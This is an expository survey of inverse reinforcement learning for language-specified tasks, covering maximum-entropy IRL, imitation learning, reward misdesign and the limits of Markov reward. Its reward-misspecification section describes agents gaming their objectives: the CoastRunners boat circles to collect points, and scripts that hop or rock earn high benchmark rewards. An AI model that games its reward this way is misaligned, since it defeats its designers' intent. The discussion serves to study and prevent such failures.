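# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Natural-Language Instructions When No Reward Function Can Be Written

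## Rewards, policies and learning a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it a numerical score for what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from examples of good behaviour and infers a score that would explain them. Researchers developed it because many tasks have no usable score, and demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying what counts as doing it well.

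Someone might tell a robot in an unfamiliar house to "go to the fruit bowl". Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, built simulated houses in which an agent had to carry out commands of this kind. Their set-up is simple enough to introduce the basic terms.

### What reinforcement learning needs

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Fu and colleagues divide each floor plan into a grid, so for a navigation command the state is the tile the agent stands on and the direction it faces. An *action* is a move the agent can make. In this grid, it can step forward one tile, turn left, turn right, or interact with an object. The *transition function* T(s′|s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. On a clear floor, stepping forward leads to the next tile with probability 1, but a robot with slipping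 wheels might get there with probability 0.9.

A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from the hallway to wherever the agent ends up. A *policy* π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each state. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Fu and colleagues used a ground-truth reward, one that captures the task exactly, of 10 for completing the task, and hid it from the learner.

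The agent's aim is to make the total reward as large as possible over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for a little less. This total is the *return*:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.99. If the only reward is the 10 at the fruit bowl, an agent that collects it after 12 steps has a return of about 8.9, and one that takes 25 steps has a return of about 7.8. So a discount just below 1 is enough to favour the shorter route without a separate rule.

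States, actions, transitions, reward and discount together form a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and an environment to act in, and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. If the transitions are known and the states are few enough to list, an algorithm can calculate the best policy exactly. Otherwise the agent learns by trial and error, which usually takes millions or billions of interactions, according to Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*.

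### Demonstrations in, reward out

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner knows the states, actions and transitions, and has *demonstrations*, which are trajectories from someone who does the task well. It must find a reward function under which that behaviour is the best available.

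They began with the case in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy. Suppose, to simplify the notation, that the expert's choice in every state carries the label "action 1". Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

Here R is the vector of rewards, one per state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the expert's action and under the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the return the expert can expect from there onwards. The condition therefore means that deviating for one step and then returning to the expert's policy must never lead, on average, to a higher-value state.

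Many reward functions pass this test, including the one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added two preferences. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and concentrated in few states. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

In practice the learner has only recordings of behaviour, such as a person walking to the fruit bowl a few times, rather than a complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm learns from such recordings in a loop, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains step by step. The algorithm guesses a reward, runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that guess, adjusts the reward so that the expert outscores every policy found so far, and repeats. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement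 learning problem, and nearly all later methods require similarly heavy computation.

Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward instead of just copying the expert because the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. A policy for reaching the fruit bowl is a plan of steps and turns that differs in every house, but the reward can be the same everywhere. Fu and colleagues point out that this reward could be a detector that responds when a fruit bowl comes into the agent's view. An agent with that reward can work out its own route in an unfamiliar house.

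An agent with a learned reward still has to do reinforcement learning, or planning, to find its route in the new house. Fu and colleagues concede that where this would take too long or be unsafe, a policy that acts straight away may be better. A learned reward is worth most when the surroundings change a lot between training and use, and the agent can practise quickly and safely in the new ones.

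### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell's formulation assumes an optimal expert, but people are not optimal. Someone walking to the fruit bowl may take a wrong turn or stop to look out of a window, and then there may be no sensible reward under which the recorded path is the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that the expert takes better trajectories more often.

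They started from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Abbeel and Ng treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For the house, the features might be the number of tiles walked, the number of doors passed and whether the bowl is in reach. If f(τ) is the vector of feature totals for a trajectory τ and θ is the vector of unknown weights, then the reward is R(τ) = θ·f(τ). If the learner's trajectories have the same average features as the expert's, the learner earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

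Many probability distributions over trajectories would give the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out of them and so has no preference for any route beyond what the averages require. The rest is a short calculation:

1. Maximise the entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), on the condition that the average features match the expert's and the probabilities add up to 1.
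2. Attach a multiplier to each condition and set the derivative to zero. This gives log P(τ) = θ·f(τ) + a constant, and the multipliers θ turn out to be the reward weights.
3. Take exponentials of both sides. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its return, p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

To turn a proportion into a probability, one divides by the sum over all trajectories:

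p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′.

Two routes with equal returns are equally likely. With the reward of 10 at the bowl, the 12-step route is about three times as likely as the 25-step one, because their returns differ by about 1.1. A wrong turn is unlikely but not impossible, so a demonstration that includes one still counts as evidence.

Learning the reward now means choosing θ so that the recorded demonstrations are as probable as possible. For m demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

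L(θ) = (1/m) Σ R(τᵢ) − log Z.

The first term increases with the reward along the demonstrated paths. Alone, it could be increased without limit by raising the reward on every tile. The second term prevents this, since raising the reward everywhere also raises Z. The likelihood improves only when the demonstrated trajectories gain reward relative to the others. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the average features under the model equal the average features of the demonstrations.

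The difficulty is Z, which sums over every possible attempt. Fu and colleagues gave their agent 30 steps per attempt and 4 actions at each step, which allows 4³⁰ action sequences, more than a billion billion. Very few of them go anywhere near the fruit bowl. The direct 12-step route has a weight of about 7,000 (the exponential of 8.9), and an aimless attempt that never arrives has a weight of 1. But there are so many aimless attempts that, with a reward of only 10, the model would put most of its probability on aimless or roundabout ones. If the demonstrations go straight to the bowl, the fitting procedure has to make the reward there several times higher or penalise each wasted step. It also has to recalculate Z every time θ changes.

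Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing the paths. All routes that pass through the kitchen doorway at a given step have the same possible continuations, so the algorithm sums the weights of those continuations once and reuses the total. It works backwards, calculating each state's total from those of the neighbouring states. For a house with 2,000 states and 30 steps, this takes a few hundred thousand additions.

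They tested the method on taxi routes, using GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh that covered more than 100,000 miles on a road network with over 300,000 states. Given the start and end of a trip that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best competing IRL method gave 77.7%. The gain over rival methods is small, though they report it as statistically significant. The experiment was possible because they had a complete map of the roads, which matters more for the later history than the gain. To save time, they restricted the sum to a smaller set of reasonably good paths.

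A robot in an unfamiliar house has no such map, and a robot that sees through a camera has far too many states to list. Later methods instead estimate Z from sampled trajectories, which brings back the heavy computation of running reinforcement learning inside the fitting loop.

The simple formula is also limited to settings where actions have deterministic outcomes, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows. It describes an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a long, safe path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is a terrible gamble. But if the transition probabilities are simply multiplied into the exponential formula, the lucky trajectory's weight is only halved, as though the agent could choose to be lucky for a small penalty. A learner using this model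 can conclude that a sensible agent would take the gamble. *Maximum causal entropy* fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at each step. The two versions agree when outcomes are deterministic.

### Copying the behaviour directly

The simplest alternative, *behaviour cloning*, uses no reward. It treats the demonstrations as worked examples, with the state as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and trains a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that learned by imitating human drivers. Training takes few resources because the agent never has to act, but errors compound when the policy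 is used. If a cloned policy turns one tile too early on the way to the fruit bowl, it faces a wall that appears in no demonstration, so its next action is closer to a guess and may take it further off course. The problem shrinks with plenty of data because the demonstrations cover more of the places where the agent might end up.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to match the expert over whole trajectories, as IRL does, without its inner loop. They questioned the need to learn a reward when the goal is to act like the expert, since a reward does not itself tell the learner how to act. They proved that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then reinforcement learning on the result, gives a policy that visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does. Their method aims for that match directly by training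 two networks in turn. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the agent's, and the agent then takes a reinforcement learning step with a reward that is high wherever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of nine control tasks, the method matched the expert at every dataset size that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of expert performance. Cloning did better with few demonstrations on Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task. The adversarial method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it required about as much interaction with the environment as training on the true reward. Fu and colleagues also note that the final discriminator, used as a reward in a new environment, is not guaranteed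 to produce expert-like behaviour.

### When the task is a sentence

Each of these methods, in its basic form, learns one task from recordings of that task. The person in the hallway has given only a five-word command. There may be recordings of people walking to other things in other houses, but the next command could be "go to the laptop", and a reward fitted to fruit bowls would not help. Luketina and colleagues observe that applying instruction-following more widely requires some automatic way to check whether the agent has done what the instruction asked. Language models raise the same difficulty. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the transition appends it to the text. Only the reward is unknown. In both settings, the problem is to decide what should count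 as success, and how a learner can find out, when the task is given as a sentence and the environment provides no reward.

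## Why some tasks have no reward function that anyone can write

Researchers give three reasons why writing a reward by hand may fail, and they often conflate them. Writing the reward may take too much work. People may write one and get it wrong, because nobody can yet spell out everything that matters in the task. Or the task may have no *Markov reward*, the usual kind, which gives a number to each state and action regardless of what happened earlier. A learner can save people the work of writing a reward, and it may pick up things they forgot to mention, but it cannot recover a Markov reward from demonstrations if none exists for the task.

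### A reward for a sentence needs an interpreter

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is hard to write a reward function for following instructions. The program must decide whether the state of the environment satisfies the instruction. This makes it a full interpreter of the instruction language, and its author has to know what every permitted instruction means in every possible situation. In the paper's example, "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the L may stand anywhere on the grid and face any way, and stray blue blocks make no difference, so the program has to accept many arrangements and reject the near misses. Writing such a program is tedious but possible for a small artificial language. Ordinary language is ambiguous and leaves much unsaid, and the paper argues that interpreting it would require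 solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

Even a small language forces arbitrary choices on whoever writes the reward function. One set of tasks has 990 instructions about where blocks should go, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. A block in the top right corner is higher than a block in the bottom left corner, but it is unclear whether that makes it "above" the other. The tasks' designers decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" and the other relations meant the next tile in that direction. The reward they programmed checks only for that reading, so it counts a gap between the two blocks as a failure even if the user would be happy with one.

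For another set of tasks, they did not write a reward function. The tasks had only 36 instructions, for arranging blocks into shapes, but about 390 million correct end states in total. They trained the agent with a reward model, a network that learns from examples which states count as success, and then judged the results of 200 attempts by eye. They say that writing a reward function was possible in theory, so the experiment does not cover tasks where writing one is impossible. The argument that rewards take too much work to write is weakest in the grid worlds where they tested it, and it gets stronger as the language gets closer to English.

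The interpreter also needs a state to inspect. In a grid world, the program can look up each block's colour and position. A robot in a kitchen has camera images, and a program that checks whether the cup is on the shelf must first find both in the picture, which takes a vision system with errors of its own. Some facts are not in the picture at all. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a test in which two of its authors watched videos of simulated robots, rated whether each had done its task, and compared their ratings with the benchmarks' scores. The correlation was 0.78 for manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, but 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching a patient's arm, and 0.26 for humanoid robots. With only two raters, these figures are imprecise. But contact force, which determines whether a scratch helps or injures, is hard to see on video. One robot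 that scored well on scratching pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Rewards that turn out to be wrong

The standard example of a wrong reward is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

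DeepMind (2020) describes the same behavior as a failure of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for steps along the way because the final outcome alone gives the agent too little to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best, and here it made circling better than finishing. Once someone has seen the boat circling, though, rewarding it for finishing, and for finishing early, looks like a simple fix. So although CoastRunners is good evidence that a wrong reward can look right, it gives little reason to think that nobody can write the right one.

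Driving is a harder case. The designer has to weigh progress, safety, the law, fuel use, the passengers' comfort and the effect on other road users in a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. At least 13 of them rewarded the car for following rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

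They examined ten of the reward functions closely, and nine of these allowed a comparison between two trips. In one, the car drives well and crashes halfway. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward pays 100 points for a complete trip, spread evenly along the way, and subtracts 30 for a collision. The crashed car earns 50 − 30 = 20, and the parked car earns 0. Raising the penalty to 100 puts the two in the right order, at −50 and 0. But a car that arrives on one trip in three and crashes on the other two would still break even with staying parked. Knox and colleagues worked out what crash rate each published reward would tolerate. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed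 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards do not apply.)

One reasonable defence of low penalties is that an agent that faces the full penalty from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and grow to its true size as the driving improves, provided that the designer keeps this training aid separate from the definition of the task. Of the ten papers they examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight described such a separation.

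Designers usually arrive at their rewards by trial and error, writing one, training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the numbers. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward in an hour-long session.

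The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of participants, the best policy under the submitted reward fell short of the real goal in at least one layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

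One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The agent adds up its rewards over time, so its best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 on every step without risking the walk to the food, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of situations. Most participants (83%) rated the situations one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Trial and error did not reliably help. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose rewards worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) settled on one that, with at least one standard learning algorithm, did clearly worse than another they had tried earlier.

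One grid world and one hour are a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole field. But few real tasks are as easy to specify as this one, whose goal fits in a sentence and could be expressed with the four numbers. The rewards that come with benchmarks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which mainly studies language models that write and revise reward code, found that a humanoid-robot benchmark can give high rewards for walking and crawling when the robot does neither recognisably. Two scripts, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much as the best trained policies.

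### A written reward as evidence about the designer

If designers often get rewards wrong, an agent should not take a written reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat the reward as an observation about what the designer wants. The reward is informative only about the situations the designer had in mind while writing it.

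*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava when she writes the reward function, so a robot that follows it literally will go through lava if that is the shortest route.

Their model uses the weighted sum of features that also appears in maximum-entropy IRL. Let w* be the weights that Alice truly cares about and w̃ the weights she writes down. The assumption is that she tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour, by her true standard, in the training environment:

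P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the vector of feature totals that the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it optimised w̃, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, and the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z. After reading her reward, the robot knows no more than before about whether lava is harmless or terrible. It then samples many candidate weights from this distribution and takes a route that does well even under the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

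Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. One approximation is to treat the reward she did write as β imaginary demonstrations with average features φ̃, and then run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

In simulated maps with 5% lava, the robot met lava much less often than one that optimised its given reward literally. This held even when the robot had only a list of 50 raw sensor values and nobody had built a lava detector. It did less well when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier had already labelled each patch of lava as something familiar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that the robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as readily as unforeseen lava.

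They tested no human designers, and the study by Booth and colleagues supports their model only in part. The study found rewards that work in some layouts and fail in others, as the model predicts. But the model also assumes that the written reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the training environment. A designer who forgets that rewards accumulate can write a reward under which the best policy, even in the training environment, is to drink for ever. An agent that reasons backwards from this reward would conclude that the designer wanted that.

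### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

All of these examples take for granted that a right reward exists, even if nobody has managed to write it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether one always does. They imagine a designer, also called Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, whom she can steer only through a reward. Alice can define her task in one of three ways:

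- as a set of acceptable policies, which should all score equally and beat every other policy;
- as an ordering of policies, for instance some great, some good and some that Bob must avoid;
- as an ordering of trajectories, so that she can prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps but also accept reaching a halfway point within twenty.

For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their main example has two states and two actions. For instance, suppose Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and presses one on every visit. Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room, either red in the first and blue in the second or the reverse.

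Bob's return is the sum of what he earns in the first room and what he earns in the second. Write A(red) for his total from always pressing red in the first room, B(red) for the same in the second, and so on. Alice needs both of these:

A(red) + B(blue) > A(red) + B(red), which means B(blue) > B(red)

A(blue) + B(red) > A(blue) + B(blue), which means B(red) > B(blue)

No reward values satisfy both conditions, because the right button in the second room depends on the one Bob presses in the first, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that earlier choice. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the ordinary instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

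Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is these counts multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
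3. Use a linear program to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε comes out above zero, the rewards capture the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into the best one. That series must pass through the fringe, so if the fringe policies are worse than the acceptable ones, the policies that come before them in the series are worse too.

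When they ran this test on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found some sets with no matching reward function in nearly every condition. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the two-room case is not a rare exception, though random sets may be very different from the tasks people care about.

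The procedure is fast, but Alice must give it a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. Someone giving a robot an instruction has neither. Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments taken separately, yet no single reward that works in all of them. The hope behind learning a reward for "go to the fruit bowl" was that one reward would work in every house. That is plausible for fruit bowls, but it is not guaranteed for tasks in general.

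### When a suitable reward does exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions. The *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton proposed, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and require five things of it:

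- *Completeness*: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
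- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same first step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from the classical theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a utility u for each whole history. A reward follows at once, since the agent can receive the change in utility at every step. But calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. In terms of utility, for a first step t and two futures A and B, it reads

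u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exists exactly when all five conditions hold. The two-room task violates the last condition. The future in which Bob presses blue is better after red and worse after blue. The discount γ(t) on the first step can shrink the gap between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order because it is never negative.

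Some ordinary instructions break the other conditions. "Be as fast as you can, but keep collisions under the limit" can violate independence. Under this instruction, a slow, safe policy is better than a fast, reckless one that exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its policy or stays in its dock, the expected number of collisions halves for both policies. The reckless policy may then fall within the limit and become the better choice. Completeness excludes goals that involve values nobody can rank against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the restrictions that people accept, often without noticing, when they express a goal as a reward.

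### How much the formal limits matter

Many of these failures disappear with a better description of the state. If the state in the two-room task includes the last button Bob pressed, the reward can be one point for pressing the other colour. *Reward Machines* (2020) generalises this by attaching a finite-state machine to the environment. Events such as breaking a decoration move the machine from one internal state to another, and a reward that depends on history becomes Markov once the agent takes the machine's state into account. Such a machine still cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a place. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one signal could count red presses and another blue ones, with a minimum for each.

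These answers are mathematically convincing, and they leave little reason to think that everyday tasks lie beyond every possible reward. But the designer still has to decide what the machine should remember and needs a program that detects the relevant events. The learner in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) does not know the machine's rules in advance, but it still has a monitor that reports the machine's current state. When the task is an English sentence, building that monitor means building the interpreter that Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to avoid.

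A reward function can also exist without being useful. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is one particular policy, a reward always exists, namely +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, and then has no need for reinforcement learning.

Despite these difficulties, a crude success check is often enough. In Hungry Thirsty, one point for every step without hunger encodes the task exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 participant-written rewards, this one performed best with two of the four algorithms. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, so much of the damage was avoidable. On longer tasks, however, an agent that acts at random may never succeed and so never receive a reward. Success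 must also be detectable, and on a real robot that again means interpreting words and camera images.

### Which claim each method needs

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model on examples of finished tasks. The case for doing this requires only that writing the reward be laborious, since people can recognise an L of red blocks more easily than they can program a definition of one. Having a language model write the reward code also reduces the labour, but the code can still reward the wrong thing. Inverse reward design assumes that people get rewards wrong, but also that a true reward exists and is among the candidates the agent considers. The Minecraft contests, in which people judge the agents' attempts, assume that people can recognise good work that they cannot define. Reward machines are the main response to tasks that have no Markov reward.

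Inferring a reward from demonstrations can help when writing one is laborious or error-prone, but not when no suitable reward exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that a reward fitted by IRL may be inadequate unless the expert's preferences meet conditions of this kind. Suppose that, in the two-room example, half of the demonstrations show red then blue and the other half blue then red. The expert pressed each button half the time in each room, so maximum-entropy IRL with one feature for each button in each room gives every button the same reward. Pressing red in both rooms, which the expert never did, therefore gets the same total reward as the demonstrated sequences.

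## What changes when the task is given in words

Even if every task a person might ask for has a suitable reward, a method that fits one reward to one task cannot follow a new command. So the learner has to fit a single function, r(s, a | ℓ), that takes the instruction ℓ as an input and gives sensible rewards for commands and houses that did not appear in training.

### One reward for many tasks

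Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, define a task as an environment E and a goal in words. The true reward is unknown for every task. The learner is given a set of tasks with an expert's trajectory for each, and must learn to carry out new instructions in familiar or new environments.

The likelihood from maximum-entropy IRL carries over, with one more average. Fu and colleagues choose θ to maximise

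L(θ) = average over tasks of [average over that task's demonstrations of log p(τ | ℓ, E)],

where p(τ | ℓ, E) = exp(R(τ | ℓ)) / Z(ℓ, E).

The weights θ are the same in every term, but each task has its own Z because the possible paths differ from house to house. Fu and colleagues had 1,004 training tasks and therefore 1,004 of these sums, all of which change whenever θ does.

They first write the objective with an arbitrary label for each task, such as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position 37, and then replace the label with the command. A new task's label has nothing in common with the old ones, so the learner can't use it to infer the task. But a new command such as "move the cup to the bathroom" shares most of its words with "move the cup to the bed" and the rest with "go to the bathroom". The objective measures only the fit to the training tasks. Whether the function also gives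 the right rewards for a new combination of words depends on the network and on how varied the training commands were, and has to be tested.

The input s also needs to change. Within a single house, the state is a tile and a direction, but tile 214 may be beside the fruit bowl in one house and in the bathroom of another, and a small house may have no tile 214. A reward that takes the tile as input therefore works for only one floor plan. Fu and colleagues' reward takes the action, the command and the agent's observation, which consists of four images facing north, south, east and west. The images have the same format in every house, and a fruit bowl looks much the same wherever it stands. Training can still use the floor plan to calculate Z, because only the reward has to work in other houses.

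The shared description can be a list of numbers instead of an image. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands a person a mug of coffee. Its reward function takes 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the gripper, the laptop, the table and the person. The list has the same 19 entries in every scene, but their values have to be measured.

A reward based on observations must be the same for two situations that look alike. "Go back to the room you started in" cannot be judged from the current view alone, because nothing in the picture marks that room as the starting point. Tasks that depend on history are therefore more common here than in the formal results on Markov rewards, where the reward could use the full state.

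The settings that people combine with language differ in what the learner starts with:

| Setting | What the learner has | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with language goals | Instructions, an environment to act in, and a reward that depends on the instruction | A policy that takes the instruction as input |
| Standard IRL | Demonstrations of one task, and its environment | A reward for that task |
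| IRL with language goals | Demonstrations paired with instructions, from many tasks and environments | A reward that takes the instruction as input, and then a policy for each new task |
| Behaviour cloning from instructions | Demonstrations paired with instructions, with no need to act | A policy that takes the instruction as input |

Reinforcement learning with language goals remains a common way to state the problem. *DexWAC* (2026), a paper on robot hands, defines the reward at each step as a function of the state, action, next state and instruction, and seeks a policy that maximises the expected return averaged over instructions. This formulation assumes the reward function is given, and IRL with language goals is one way to supply it. Behaviour cloning needs no reward function, but a cloned policy has to interpret the command and plan the route at once. Fu and colleagues point out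 that if either part fails in a new house, the whole system fails. A learned reward function only has to interpret the command, not plan the route.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes Ng and Russell's test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) suggests choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad. Maximum-entropy IRL already excludes a constant reward when all attempts have the same length, because such a reward makes all paths equally likely, and it would then be very unlikely for every demonstrator to walk straight to the bowl.

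Other alternatives are harder to exclude. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential-based shaping*, which adds a bonus to each move from state s to state s′:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero wherever an attempt ends. For the fruit bowl, Φ could be minus the number of steps still needed to get there. The agent then gains about 1 for each step toward the bowl and loses about 1 for each step away. When the discounted bonuses are summed along a path, every intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. An agent that starts 12 steps away therefore gets 12 extra, whether it goes directly, takes a detour or wanders forever. Since every path gains the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. In the maximum-entropy formula, the bonus multiplies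 both exp(R(τ)) and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that scaling and potential-based shaping never change the best policy, and that any other transformation can change it unless one assumes more about the environment. Designers can use this result to add bonuses that, unlike the points in CoastRunners, never turn circling into the best policy. But the same result means that a learner that infers rewards from behaviour cannot distinguish a person who wants to be at the fruit bowl from one who enjoys every step towards it.

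Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what a learner could recover from unlimited demonstrations, depending on how it assumes the demonstrator behaves. A perfect demonstrator reveals which actions are best in each state and little else. For example, someone who never steps in lava might consider it slightly worse than grass or a thousand times worse. A demonstrator whose mistakes follow the maximum-entropy model reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. The only changes to the reward that the learner then cannot detect are potential-based shaping and *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

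If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it, so *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the limit as a potential that depends on the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit beyond small grids to much more general sets of states and actions, where the learner also gets no information about states the demonstrator has no chance of visiting.

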